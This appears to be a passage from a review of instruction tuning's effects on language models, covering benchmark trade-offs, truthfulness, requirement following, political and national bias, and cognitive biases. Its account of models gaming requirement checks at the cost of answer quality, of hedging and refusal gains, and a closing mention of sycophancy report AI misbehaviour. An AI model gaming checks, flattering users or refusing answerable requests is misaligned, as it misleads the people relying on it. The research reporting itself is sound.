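FLAN's data produced the best MMLU score and the worst AlpacaEval score of all twelve datasets. Training on worked reasoning nearly tripled the mathematics score but hardly helped in conversation. A developer who chose data by benchmark results could therefore end up with a poor assistant, while choosing by GPT-4's preferences could miss losses elsewhere. For example, ShareGPT did best on AlpacaEval but lowered the score on a reading test in eleven languages from 43.2 to 30.5. Eight of the twelve datasets lowered that score, probably because they contained little text in languages other than English.

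The two Alpaca rows show how much the training answers matter. The datasets are the same size and have similar prompts, but having GPT-4 write the answers nearly tripled the win rate while adding only 2 points on MMLU. Some of the gain in win rate may reflect GPT-4's bias toward long answers or its own style.

Mixing datasets gave the best average, but not the best result on every test. The Tulu mixture scored well on all of them, but 14 points lower on AlpacaEval than ShareGPT alone. The base model also made a large difference. After training on the Tulu mixture, Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, won 23.5% of AlpacaEval comparisons, while the similarly sized Llama-2 won 57.3%. Llama-2 was pretrained on nearly seven times as much text.

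Wang and colleagues also had 18 researchers and students judge answers to 332 instructions. The judges marked an answer as acceptable if it dealt with the request, had no significant errors and did not repeat itself. A 65-billion-parameter model trained on the human mixture gave more acceptable answers than the 7-billion-parameter Tulu. GPT-4 had ranked Tulu higher, with a win rate of 48.6% compared with 43.4% for the larger model. A model can apparently win more comparisons while giving fewer acceptable answers.

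### Truthfulness

Supervised training barely raised GPT-3's score for true and informative answers on TruthfulQA. Detailed results from Ouyang and colleagues show that the supervised model stated fewer falsehoods, but mainly by saying less. The table gives percentages for the 175-billion-parameter models. In the last two columns, the prompt instructed the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it was certain.

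| Model | True | True and informative | True, told to admit doubt | True and informative, told to admit doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4 | 25.1 | 43.8 | 24.2 |
| Supervised | 51.5 | 27.1 | 85.2 | 20.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 75.5 | 75.2 | 94.4 | 58.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with pretraining text | 71.2 | 68.9 | 61.0 | 31.5 |

With the ordinary prompt, the share of answers that were true but uninformative rose from about 3% to 24% after supervised training. When told to admit doubt, the supervised model avoided falsehoods 85% of the time, but only about a fifth of its answers were both true and informative. Scoring truthfulness alone would have made the model look much more helpful than it was.

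Supervised training can work better with different training answers. In Wang and colleagues' tests of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, the share of true and informative answers rose from 23.6% to 33.4% after training on FLAN's data, 48.6% on Open Assistant and 60.0% on ShareGPT. OpenAI's models had written many of the ShareGPT answers, so LLaMA may have picked up habits that those models had learned from preference training. Larger LLaMA models stated more correct facts but also hedged and declined to answer more often, so their overall scores hardly improved.

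TruthfulQA covers only popular misconceptions. For tasks such as summarization, where the answer should stick to a given text, labelers found invented information in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. That comparison includes the effect of preference training. InstructGPT could also accept a false premise, as when it offered several theories about why it is important to eat socks after meditating.

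Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested longer factual answers from a small Qwen model after supervised training alone, asking it for biographies of 500 people and checking each claim against Wikipedia. After training on 3,468 answers from Open Assistant, only 36.0% of the model's claims were supported. Training on the much larger Tulu 3 dataset gave 34.4%. Qwen's official instruct version reached 60.5%, but it declined to write 243 of the biographies, while the two supervised models declined almost none.

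The team suspected that the training answers contained unfamiliar facts, the problem Gekhman and colleagues had studied. For each claim in an answer, they asked the base model five questions, with two attempts at each. They kept the claim if the replies to at least two questions supported it and the replies to no more than two contradicted it. Another model then rewrote the answers without the rejected claims. About 79% of the factual claims remained.

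Training on the rewritten answers raised the share of supported claims to 56.2%, but the model now declined to write 252 biographies. Unsupported claims fell from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, and supported ones fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Whether this makes the model more helpful depends on how much harm a false claim would do. Becker and colleagues describe the model as answering more cautiously, since it became more accurate but gave less information.

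### Following explicit requirements

InstructGPT met requirements stated in a prompt more often than GPT-3 and was less likely to attempt the wrong task. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that it did worse on prompts with several requirements, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. It also struggled to write a summary with a set number of sentences.

More recent models handle such requests much better. Most of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's gain on IFEval came from the supervised stage, but on harder tests more of the gain comes from the later stages. Ettinger and colleagues report these scores for the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model (AlpacaEval 2 is a newer version of AlpacaEval that corrects for answer length).

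| After | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 87.7 | 29.7 | 42.2 |
| Preference training | 87.3 | 36.3 | 69.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 88.8 | 39.7 | 59.8 |

Later training added only one point on IFEval, but 10 points on IFBench, whose requirements are less familiar. Reinforcement learning improved both instruction-following scores but lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 10 points, which suggests that a model can get better at following requirements while giving worse answers.

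Yoon and colleagues found the same pattern in three Olmo 3 models, each of which met more requirements after reinforcement learning but gave worse answers. In their own experiments, they rewarded five small models only for passing the program's checks. The average share of IFBench requirements met rose from 27.0% to 44.9%, while the quality of the answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10.

Their remedy adds a bonus for answers that also fit the request. The bonus is based on the answer's probability under the original model, given the request without the added requirement. Because a model can inflate this probability by repeating itself, an answer that is too probable earns nothing. With this reward, the models met 34.6% of the requirements, and quality stayed at 4.6. Ettinger and colleagues had tried to prevent the problem by mixing in other tasks and a model judge's scores. That protected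 AlpacaEval results in a test on a smaller model, but it evidently didn't prevent every loss of quality in the released models.

The best supervised data for teaching a model to follow requirements may differ from the best data for teaching it to give good answers. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), training on a small, carefully selected part of a dataset improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset was consistently better on IFEval, which tests whether answers meet stated requirements. The paper concludes that following requirements depends more on covering enough kinds of instruction, so LIMA's success with 1,000 examples may not fully extend to this skill.

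### How much supervised training achieves now

With modern data, supervised training alone can produce a better assistant than some official releases that had further training. In *Infinity Instruct*, Li, Du and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several base models on 7.4 million general examples, some of them from FLAN, and 1.5 million conversational ones. Their version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.9% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 20.9% for Meta's own instruct model. At 70 billion parameters, their version scored 46.1% and Meta's scored 38.1%.

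The advantage was only one point with Qwen2 7B, and there was none with Yi 1.5 9B. GPT-4 had also helped find weak areas that needed more training data, which may have steered the training toward answers that similar judges rate highly. Scores depended heavily on the choice of data. On the same Llama base model, other well-known instruction datasets gave scores between 2.0% and 28.0%.

In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for a larger model. They trained the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, which has 106 billion parameters, on nine million public examples, after removing examples that closely matched their test questions. The table compares this model with the official release, which was also trained with reinforcement learning, and with their own finished model.

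| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Official GLM-4.5-Air | 83.0 | 33.6 |
| Supervised training only | 88.3 | 57.8 |
| Rufus-Air, after all stages | 95.4 | 76.9 |

Supervised training beat the official release by a wide margin on IFBench, though the later stages added another 19 points. The supervised training also relied indirectly on reinforcement learning, because models trained that way, such as DeepSeek-R1, wrote some of the answers it used.

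The larger gaps were in conversation and open-ended writing. On a test of following instructions over several turns, the model scored 31.1% after supervised training and two rounds of reinforcement learning for reasoning and programming. Reinforcement learning for instruction following raised this to 55.8%. In creative writing, a final round of preference training raised the win rate from 38.6% to 53.0%, still below the official release's 60.3%.

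Most of these results rely on programs or model judges. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) is a rare recent test with human judges, in the narrow field of Islamic ethics. Experts compared answers to 150 new questions without knowing which model had written them. They preferred a model whose training included about 2,800 expert-approved answers in 51.3% of judgements, and one trained without those answers in 14.4%. Adding 5,400 preference pairs brought a much smaller gain, 28.0% against 20.9%, which could have been due to chance. The experts were judging how well the answers fitted a particular ethical tradition, so the result may not apply to ordinary requests, where Olmo 3 gained far more from preference training.

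## Does it change social and political bias?

Wei and colleagues warned that labelled datasets can contain biases, which a model fine-tuned on them may carry into tasks it has never trained on. They left reducing bias to future work. The supervised loss treats every label as correct, even an unfair one. If annotators marked comments in one dialect as rude more often than those in another, a model trained on their labels would learn to do the same. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* describes a prompt collection that leaves out datasets with potentially harmful content, but datasets that look harmless can also have slanted labels.

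Researchers have tested models for stereotypes, offensive language and political leanings, with mixed results. Supervised fine-tuning can change how a model describes people, but the direction of the change seems to depend on the answers in the training data.

### Paired sentences

A common stereotype test compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "The engineer said he was late" and "The engineer said she was late". A model that consistently assigns a higher probability to "he" for engineers and "she" for nurses has learned to associate those jobs with gender. The model doesn't have to answer a question, so the test works on base models as well as assistants.

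Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT in this way, using modified versions of two datasets: Winogender, which covers gender and occupations, and CrowS-Pairs, which covers a wider range of stereotypes. They turned the two probabilities in each pair into shares that add up to 1, then calculated the entropy

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

where p is the share of one sentence. Entropy measures how undecided the model is, in bits. A model with no preference scores 1 bit.

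| Share of the stereotyped sentence | Share of the other sentence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| 90% | 10% | 0.47 |
| 10% | 90% | 0.47 |

By this measure, InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3. When instructed to be respectful, it had lower entropy, which counts as more bias.

This result is hard to interpret because a strong preference against the stereotype gets the same score as a strong preference for it, as the last two rows of the table show. Ouyang and colleagues found no clear pattern in the preferences. The model given the respectful prompt seemed more certain of its choices, whether or not they were stereotypical.

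Suppose a model's shares for the two sentences go from 60/40 to 90/10 in every pair, and it favours the stereotyped sentence in half of the pairs both before and after. Its entropy falls from 0.97 to 0.47, but it favours stereotypes no more often. Supervised fine-tuning could easily have this effect, because it tends to make a model's answers less varied. To measure stereotyping, a researcher would therefore also have to count how often the model prefers the stereotyped sentence.

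### Offensive language

To measure toxicity, meaning rude or hateful language, Ouyang and colleagues had the models continue text from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of openings that often lead to offensive continuations. An automatic scorer rated the continuations, and labelers judged those that three 175-billion-parameter models wrote for 1,729 openings. The team chose many highly toxic openings, so the absolute scores are higher than in the standard test.

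InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when both were instructed to be respectful. Without that instruction, the advantage disappeared. When both were instructed to produce toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. The training seems to have made the model better at following instructions, with little effect on how toxic it was by default.

The model with supervised training alone was the least toxic, but labelers also rated it lowest for continuing the text sensibly and liked its output least. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it wrote very short or broken replies. Very short replies have little room for insults, so the low toxicity may reflect the length of the replies more than the model's attitudes.

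Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that removing offensive language can make a model worse at handling text from under-represented groups, because the training data links some of those groups' language with toxicity.

### Occupations

Stereotypes can also affect how a model treats the person asking a question. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) put 100 questions from each of 20 professions to two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3 8B. They followed each question with a remark about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." They then looked for differences in the text of the answers and in the models' internal representations of the user.

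For the text, they averaged two standard formulas for reading level, which use features such as sentence length and the share of difficult words. For the internal measure, they compared the network's activity on sentences by self-described experts with its activity on sentences by beginners. If e is the difference between the two averages and h is the network's activity at the end of a prompt, the expertise score is

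E = h · e / ‖e‖.

A higher score means the model represents the user as more of an expert. Adding the direction e to the network's activity raised the reading level of its answers, and subtracting e lowered it.

In an appendix, Fuentes and Mueller compare the base and instruct versions. The instruct models generally scored higher on expertise, but the order of the demographic groups stayed much the same. Differences in reading level by race and gender also remained fairly stable. The main new gap was that, in most professions, the instruct models wrote at a higher reading level for users who reported a high income than for those who reported a low one.

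The gaps in reading level by age and education widened too, though it makes sense to give a child a simpler answer. Income is a worse guide to what someone knows, especially when the user has stated a profession. The gaps may have widened because post-training taught the models to adapt to the user, and they also adapted to details that should not matter.

The internal differences did not always follow familiar prejudices. The larger Gemma model, for instance, had high expertise scores for users who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or low-income. The differences also did not always affect decisions. When the instruct models judged 111 CVs for an IT job, with names changed to suggest different races and genders, hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. The larger Gemma model's acceptance rates ranged from 76.6% to 80.2% across groups. A fair result in one test doesn't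 rule out unequal treatment elsewhere, as the income gap shows.

### Cultural norms

Instruct versions of different models can also move in opposite directions. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) presents models with situations in which a local custom conflicts with someone's personal preference. In one, a diner in the United States can leave the customary tip of 15% to 20% or round the bill to the nearest dollar. The model has to choose between following the norm and allowing the preference.

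The instruct version of Llama allowed personal preferences much more often than its base version, and Qwen's did so slightly more often. DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards following the norm, Mistral more so. Borah and colleagues suggest that different training goals could explain this, since respect and appropriateness favour the norm while helpfulness and freedom of choice favour the user. They did not test this, and the training data could differ in many other ways.

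Neither choice is correct in general, so a shift towards one is not necessarily a bias. The differences between countries are more worrying. The instruct models chose personal preferences over the norm more often in Western and Latin American settings than in much of Asia, the Middle East and North Africa. Changing the country shifted their choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender.

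People seem to disagree about their own customs more than such a pattern suggests. In one study, participants from five countries agreed with each other least when they judged situations in their own culture. The models could often match the majority's choice, but the highest correlation with the level of human disagreement was only 0.24.

### Training a model to write balanced descriptions

Developers can use fine-tuning to reduce a bias. *Compositional Bias Control in Large Language Models* (Mahesh, 2025) tested whether supervised or preference training does this better. English speakers tend to associate words such as "confident" and "assertive" with men, and "caring" and "supportive" with women. The training aimed to make a model use at least one word of each kind when completing a sentence such as "The nurse was".

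Mahesh trained each copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on one of two datasets. The supervised set had 750 balanced sentences, meaning sentences with both kinds of word. The preference set, used for DPO, had 750 pairs, each with a balanced sentence marked as better than an unbalanced one. The supervised copies produced balanced sentences 99.87% of the time, and the DPO copies did so about 4.5% of the time. About two-thirds of the DPO copies' sentences had neither kind of word.

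Mahesh concludes that preference training can't teach this sort of rule, because a comparison shows only that one sentence is better than another, not that a sentence must have both properties. A simpler possible explanation is that preference training does little for answers that are very rare at the start, and none of the three untrained models Mahesh tested for comparison combined the two kinds of word. Mahesh also used a learning rate four times as high for the supervised copies, and gives no score for Llama 3.1 8B before the extra training.

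The supervised result is less impressive than it looks, because a program made the training sentences from 18 templates and two lists of ten words, and the test counted words from the same lists. The test sentences also don't mention anyone's gender, so the study doesn't show that the model would describe a male and a female nurse in the same way. Still, the study shows that a few hundred supervised examples can almost completely change how a model describes people, even after extensive post-training.

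### Political questionnaires

Several studies place base models near the political centre and instruct models to the left. *Only a Little to the Left* (Faulborn, Sen and colleagues, 2025) tested four base models and seven tuned ones, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It used 89 statements from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades, and the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz with little documentation.

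The wording of a question can change a model's answer, so the researchers prepared three versions of each statement, one reversed to express the opposite political view. They combined these with ten ways of asking for a response and ran each prompt three times, producing 88,110 responses. A classifier then labeled each response as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated.

For statements from one side of politics, B is the share of answers that agree minus the share that disagree. The overall score is

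(B_right − B_left) / 2,

which runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right). A model that agrees with 80% of left-wing statements and disagrees with 20% has a B_left of 0.6. If it agrees with 30% of right-wing statements and disagrees with 70%, its B_right is −0.4, and its overall score is −0.5.

All the base models scored around zero overall. The tuned versions of Falcon, Llama and Mistral were clearly further left. GPT-4 was close to the centre and GPT-3.5 was well to the left. Even the most left-leaning models were only about halfway to the extreme. The Political Compass Test exaggerated the lean of some models, including GPT-3.5.

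A score of zero doesn't always mean that a model is balanced. A model that agrees with 70% of all statements, regardless of content, has a B of 0.4 for both sides and an overall score of 0. A model that answers at random also has an overall score of 0. Faulborn and colleagues discarded about a third of the responses because the classifier was not confident enough about them, and they report large uncertainty for the base models. The base version of Llama 2 7B scored moderately left when prompted for its "opinion" on a statement, but far to the right when prompted with "Please respond". Its overall score is near the centre because it averages very different results.

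Averaging over subjects can also hide differences. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared 43 models with American legislators, judges and voters. Many models that looked moderate overall took strongly liberal positions on some subjects and strongly conservative ones on others. The researchers avoid the term "political bias" because it implies a neutral point that nobody has defined. A score that moves away from zero on a questionnaire shows that a model's stated positions have changed, but not whether the change is a fault.

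### Measuring politics without a questionnaire

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, used three political tests and three measures of text that the models wrote freely. The first measure compared the models' wording with speeches in the US Congress, where Democrats more often use phrases such as "gun violence" and Republicans phrases such as "illegal immigrants". For the second, GPT-4o mini classified the models' policy recommendations as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. For the third, it rated how positively the models wrote about 290 public figures.

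Conversational models leaned left on all four measures. Base models scored near the centre on the political tests but leaned mildly left on the other three. Rozado suggests that base models often answer test questions incoherently, which would hide a lean. Incoherent writing could also weaken the signal in the free text, so the mild scores may understate the lean too.

The other measures also have problems. The judge, GPT-4o mini, is itself a tuned model and may have political leanings, and Democratic phrases such as "health insurance" may be more common in everyday English than Republican ones such as "balanced budget". But the phrase count doesn't use a judge, and it had a correlation of 0.80 with published ratings of 48 news outlets. Three rather different measures also gave the same direction of bias for base models, which is reassuring.

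Every base model's combined score still showed less bias than that of the least biased conversational model. Post-training, or the clearer answers that come with it, evidently made the lean much easier to detect.

### Favouring countries

The strongest evidence that bias can begin in post-training comes from a test about international disputes. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared the base and chat versions of seven models from different companies. They described conflicts between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft after an incursion, and asked the models which country had acted more justifiably.

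Bladon and Bent swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names, and also asked which country had acted less justifiably. A model that favours a country should change its answer when the question is reversed. Only 31 of the 79 scenarios passed this check often enough for the main analysis. They measured the preference for China in log-odds, log P(China) − log P(other country), where 0 is neutral. The table shows the results for the Chinese models with English prompts.

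| Model | Company | Base | Chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| GLM 4 9B | Zhipu | −1.47 | −0.10 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 01.AI | −0.47 | −0.72 |

A score of +2.91 corresponds to odds of about 18 to 1, or a 95% chance of siding with China. For Qwen's base version, the chance was 46%, which is not significantly different from neutral. The three Western models (Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 4) moved against China by 0.72 to 2.04.

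Six of the seven models shifted in the direction their developer's location would suggest. This could be luck, since seven coin tosses give a split at least this uneven one time in eight. A test that also uses the size of the shifts gave stronger evidence (p = 0.032), but Qwen was the only Chinese model to end up clearly in favour of China.

Qwen's preference persisted across several checks, though telling it to be neutral reduced the score from 3.09 to 1.37 on one version of the question. With invented countries, it favoured the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" most and the English-sounding "Bretherland" least, so it wasn't just repeating facts about real countries.

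The preference was much weaker when Qwen explained its reasoning before choosing. Its score at the moment of choosing fell to +0.84, and across 60 answers it sided with China barely more often than with the other country. A strong preference in the first token of a forced answer may therefore have little effect on a longer reply.

The bias also varied with the language of the prompt. Mistral's chat version went from disfavouring France in English (−1.46) to favouring it in French (+0.45). Bladon and Bent are cautious about this result because Mistral often assigned little probability to either permitted answer.

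### Political content in the training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found evidence that models' political positions begin before fine-tuning. They used language models to classify samples of documents from the training data of Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Most documents were neutral or unrelated to politics. The table shows the rest.

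| Training data | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.8 |
| Olmo 3, later base training | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.7 |
| Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.3 |
| Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.6 |
| Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Olmo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

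The post-training data had less political content, but that content was more one-sided. The classifier missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

Ceron and colleagues then compared the positions in the data with those of the models on eight issues, such as social welfare, migration and the environment. For the data, they calculated

(S − O) / (S + O),

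where S is the number of documents that support a policy and O the number that oppose it. For the models, they used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. They asked about each statement in 72 ways and collected 30 answers each time, or 2,160 answers per statement.

Olmo 3's positions kept the same direction from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and preference training to the final version. They favoured more social welfare and environmental protection, for example, and opposed restrictive migration policy. Across the eight issues, the correlation between data and model was 0.91 or 0.92 for the base model, 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.93 after preference training. The correlation was 0.88 for Falcon and 0.66 for Pythia, but Pythia's was not statistically significant, probably because many of its answers were invalid.

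Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that these correlations don't show that the data caused the positions. Each correlation is based on only eight issues, and the pretraining collections were very similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between them. A model would probably match a collection it had never been trained on almost as well as its own. For the same reason, the high correlation after supervised fine-tuning can't show whether Olmo 3 got its positions from the fine-tuning data or already had them.

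### Assigning a change to one stage of training

These results may conflict partly because tuning can change how consistently a model answers without changing which side it favors. Suppose a base model supports a policy in 60% of its answers and opposes it in 40%. Its average position is 0.2 on a scale from −1 (always opposes) to 1 (always supports), which is easy to mistake for neutrality. If the tuned version supports the policy in 95% of its answers, the score rises to 0.9. That is a large change in a study that measures the size of the score, but no change in one that measures only its direction.

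Fine-tuning may only make an existing bias visible. This is plausible for Olmo 3, because Karouzos and colleagues found that its answers on contested topics became much less varied after supervised fine-tuning. It could also explain why Rozado found a mild lean in base models when they wrote freely. It fits Qwen less well, because the base version put almost all its probability on the two permitted answers and still showed no preference for China. Bladon and Bent think post-training probably created Qwen's bias, but for most models they can't rule out that it only revealed one that already existed.

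A single method of measuring bias may not suit both base and instruction-tuned models. Base models often fail to answer questionnaires, and the solved examples that usually help them could influence their political answers. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to paired sentences avoids this problem, but it doesn't measure how an assistant would reply to a real question.

Companies seldom describe the training stages in enough detail to separate their effects, so even a perfect measurement wouldn't show which stage caused the change. This applies to most of the models in the studies of occupations, cultural norms and politics. Bladon and Bent say they can't tell which part of post-training matters, or whether any company intended the result.

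Comparing checkpoints, the versions of a model saved after each stage, removes part of this uncertainty. If a bias is absent from the base model but present in the supervised checkpoint, the later preference training can't have caused it. Bladon and Bent recommend this comparison as the next step for their own test. But it measures a whole stage at once, so it can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data. A stage might also have a different effect if it came earlier or later.

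Ceron and colleagues made such a comparison with Olmo 3 and found that neither supervised fine-tuning nor preference training reversed the direction of the model's political positions. This is good evidence against the idea that post-training always creates a political lean from nothing. It is weaker evidence about how much each stage added, because the base model's answers were less consistent and showed no significant position on two of the eight issues.

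Olmo 3 is also an imperfect starting point. Its base training already included instruction data, so its base version may have picked up some positions from the kind of text used in fine-tuning. This is less of a concern because Falcon's base version had similar positions. But only Olmo 3 had data and checkpoints for every stage, and the test covered policy issues, so the test doesn't show whether Qwen's preference for China came from supervised or preference training.

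To find out what the data contributes, researchers have to change only the data. Rozado's study comes close to this with two models, LeftwingGPT and RightwingGPT, which were further fine-tuned on politically slanted text. Each model's policy recommendations and tone towards public figures leaned in the intended direction. RightwingGPT used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones, while LeftwingGPT favoured Democratic phrases much more strongly. Rozado can't say whether LeftwingGPT's training was more slanted or whether Republican phrases are just rarer in ordinary writing.

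## Does it make a model's judgements less sound?

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of good reasoning. One such standard is that a decision shouldn't change when only irrelevant details of the problem change. Psychologists test this by giving people two versions of a question and comparing the answers, and researchers have done the same with language models. Instruction-tuned models often show stronger biases than their base models. As with political bias, though, tuning may only reveal an existing bias, because a base model that hardly responds to a question's content can't show one.

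### Three biases from psychology

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, adapted three classic experiments.

The decoy effect occurs when a clearly inferior option changes a choice between two others. Suppose a shop sells one phone for $130 with a quality rating of 40 and another for $350 with a rating of 60. It then adds a third phone for $400 with a rating of 50. This phone is worse than the $350 one in both respects, so nobody should want it, but it makes people more likely to choose the $350 phone.

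The certainty effect is a tendency to overvalue a sure gain. Given a 20% chance of $4,000 or a 25% chance of $3,000, people tend to choose the first. If both chances are quadrupled, to 80% and 100%, many people switch to the certain $3,000. The $4,000 option is worth more on average both times ($800 against $750, then $3,200 against $3,000). A cautious person could reasonably choose the $3,000 option in both cases, but switching is inconsistent because the ratio between the chances is the same.

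Belief bias means judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. Someone might argue that every diamond is a gem and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds must be transparent. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the transparent gems might all be other stones. If the same argument used invented words, the reader would have no belief about the conclusion to rely on.

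Itzhak and colleagues filled templates with different products, prices, prizes and statements to make hundreds of prompts for each bias. Control prompts left out the feature that should trigger the bias, and treatment prompts included it. The score is

S = (share of target answers in treatment) − (share of target answers in control).

A model that chooses the target phone in 70% of control prompts and 90% of treatment prompts scores 0.20. For belief bias, the target is the correct answer, so the score is how much more often the model is right when believability points towards the correct answer than when the words are invented.

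The table compares three base models with their tuned versions. Flan-T5 is T5 after training on an enlarged FLAN collection. DaVinci-003 was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

| Bias | GPT-3 | DaVinci-003 | T5 | Flan-T5 | Mistral 7B | Mistral Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy, dearer target | −0.15 | −0.02 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.03 | 0.24 |
| Decoy, cheaper target | −0.17 | 0.08 | −0.15 | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
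| Certainty | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief, valid arguments | 0.00 | 0.21 | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief, invalid arguments | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

The tuned model scored higher in 14 of the 15 pairs, though the differences for T5's certainty effect and Mistral's cheaper decoy were not statistically significant. The exception was Flan-T5 when the target was the more expensive product. It chose that product almost every time even without a decoy, so a decoy could not raise that share. Flan-T5 is the most useful case here because its extra training used instruction data but no human preferences.

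### Were the base models unbiased, or just not answering?

The tuned models wrote out their choices, but the base models tended to reply with more questions. For the base models, the team therefore compared the probabilities of the allowed answers, correcting for how likely each was after the word "Answer:" alone.

GPT-3 picked the last option almost every time in the decoy test, whatever it was. The prompts listed the options in every possible order, so a model that always picked the last one would choose the target in half of the two-option prompts and a third of the three-option ones. Its score would be 1/3 − 1/2 = −0.17, which is almost exactly what GPT-3 got. The same habit would give a score of 0 for the certainty effect, which is also GPT-3's result, so these scores don't show that GPT-3 weighed the options sensibly.

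The belief bias score has a similar problem, since a model that calls every argument valid gets a 0. Among the three GPT-3 models, belief bias rose along with accuracy, possibly because a model must be able to judge arguments before a believable conclusion can mislead it. But more accurate models aren't always more biased, since GPT-4 was both more accurate than DaVinci-003 and less biased on this task.

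A few examples of the answer format might have revealed any biases hidden in the base models. When Itzhak and colleagues added examples on unrelated subjects, such as choosing between a white and a black shirt, most base models' scores stayed low. But Mistral's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the instruct version's score without examples. For that bias, tuning may have done no more than a few examples could. The other results are better evidence that tuning created or strengthened a bias.

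### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, looked for the source of the biases with a method they call cross-tuning. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two instruction datasets. One was 350,000 examples sampled from the Flan collection, and the other was Tulu-2, which is largely conversations. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the starting values of newly added weights, for a total of 12 models.

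T5 trained on Tulu-2 should resemble OLMo trained on Tulu-2 if the instruction data determines the biases, and T5 trained on Flan if the base model does. Repeating the runs with different seeds shows how much the scores vary by chance.

The team tested 32 biases, including anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. They treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured how well the models formed groups. For one model, the silhouette score is

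s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is its average distance from the other models in its group and b is its average distance from those in the other group. A score near 1 means clearly separate groups, and a score near 0 means overlapping ones.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, scores for individual scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
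| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |

The base model mattered more than the instruction data, though even the groups of models that shared a base overlapped considerably. The team found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained on Tulu-2 or ShareGPT.

Tuning also moved the two base models' belief scores in opposite directions. On valid arguments, OLMo's score fell from 0.04 to −0.32 in its original tuned version, while T5's rose from −0.03 to 0.50. After the swap, most OLMo models still had negative scores and most T5 models had positive ones.

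Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining. But OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so the pretraining text may not be the cause. The team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and this might limit how far the instruction data can change a model. This is less of a concern because the Llama 2 and Mistral versions had full fine-tuning. The earlier Tulu mixture included FLAN data, so the two instruction datasets may have overlapped. The main test covered only two base models.

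The design also can't show whether tuning creates bias. It explains differences between tuned models, so it would miss a bias that every instruction dataset adds equally. Before tuning, OLMo and T5 had almost the same belief scores. Perhaps each already had a hidden tendency that tuning brought out, or perhaps they learned different things from the same examples. The team assumes that hidden tendencies exist but doesn't measure them.

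Newer models may need to be tested for different biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven released models on six biases. Anchoring was the only one in the human direction, at +0.163 on a scale from −1 to 1. Framing, where people choose differently depending on whether a problem mentions gains or losses, was reversed, at −0.336. The reversed effect is still a bias, because the wording is irrelevant to the choice. Models that reasoned before answering were no less biased. The study used only five test items per bias, and it included no base models, so it doesn't show what tuning contributed.

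### Following a hint

A hint in the prompt can also change a model's answer. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) tested seven kinds of misleading cue on five pairs of base and instruct models. In one cue, the user suggests a wrong answer. Others include an irrelevant fact, solved examples with wrong labels, and an invented earlier reply in which the assistant chose the wrong option.

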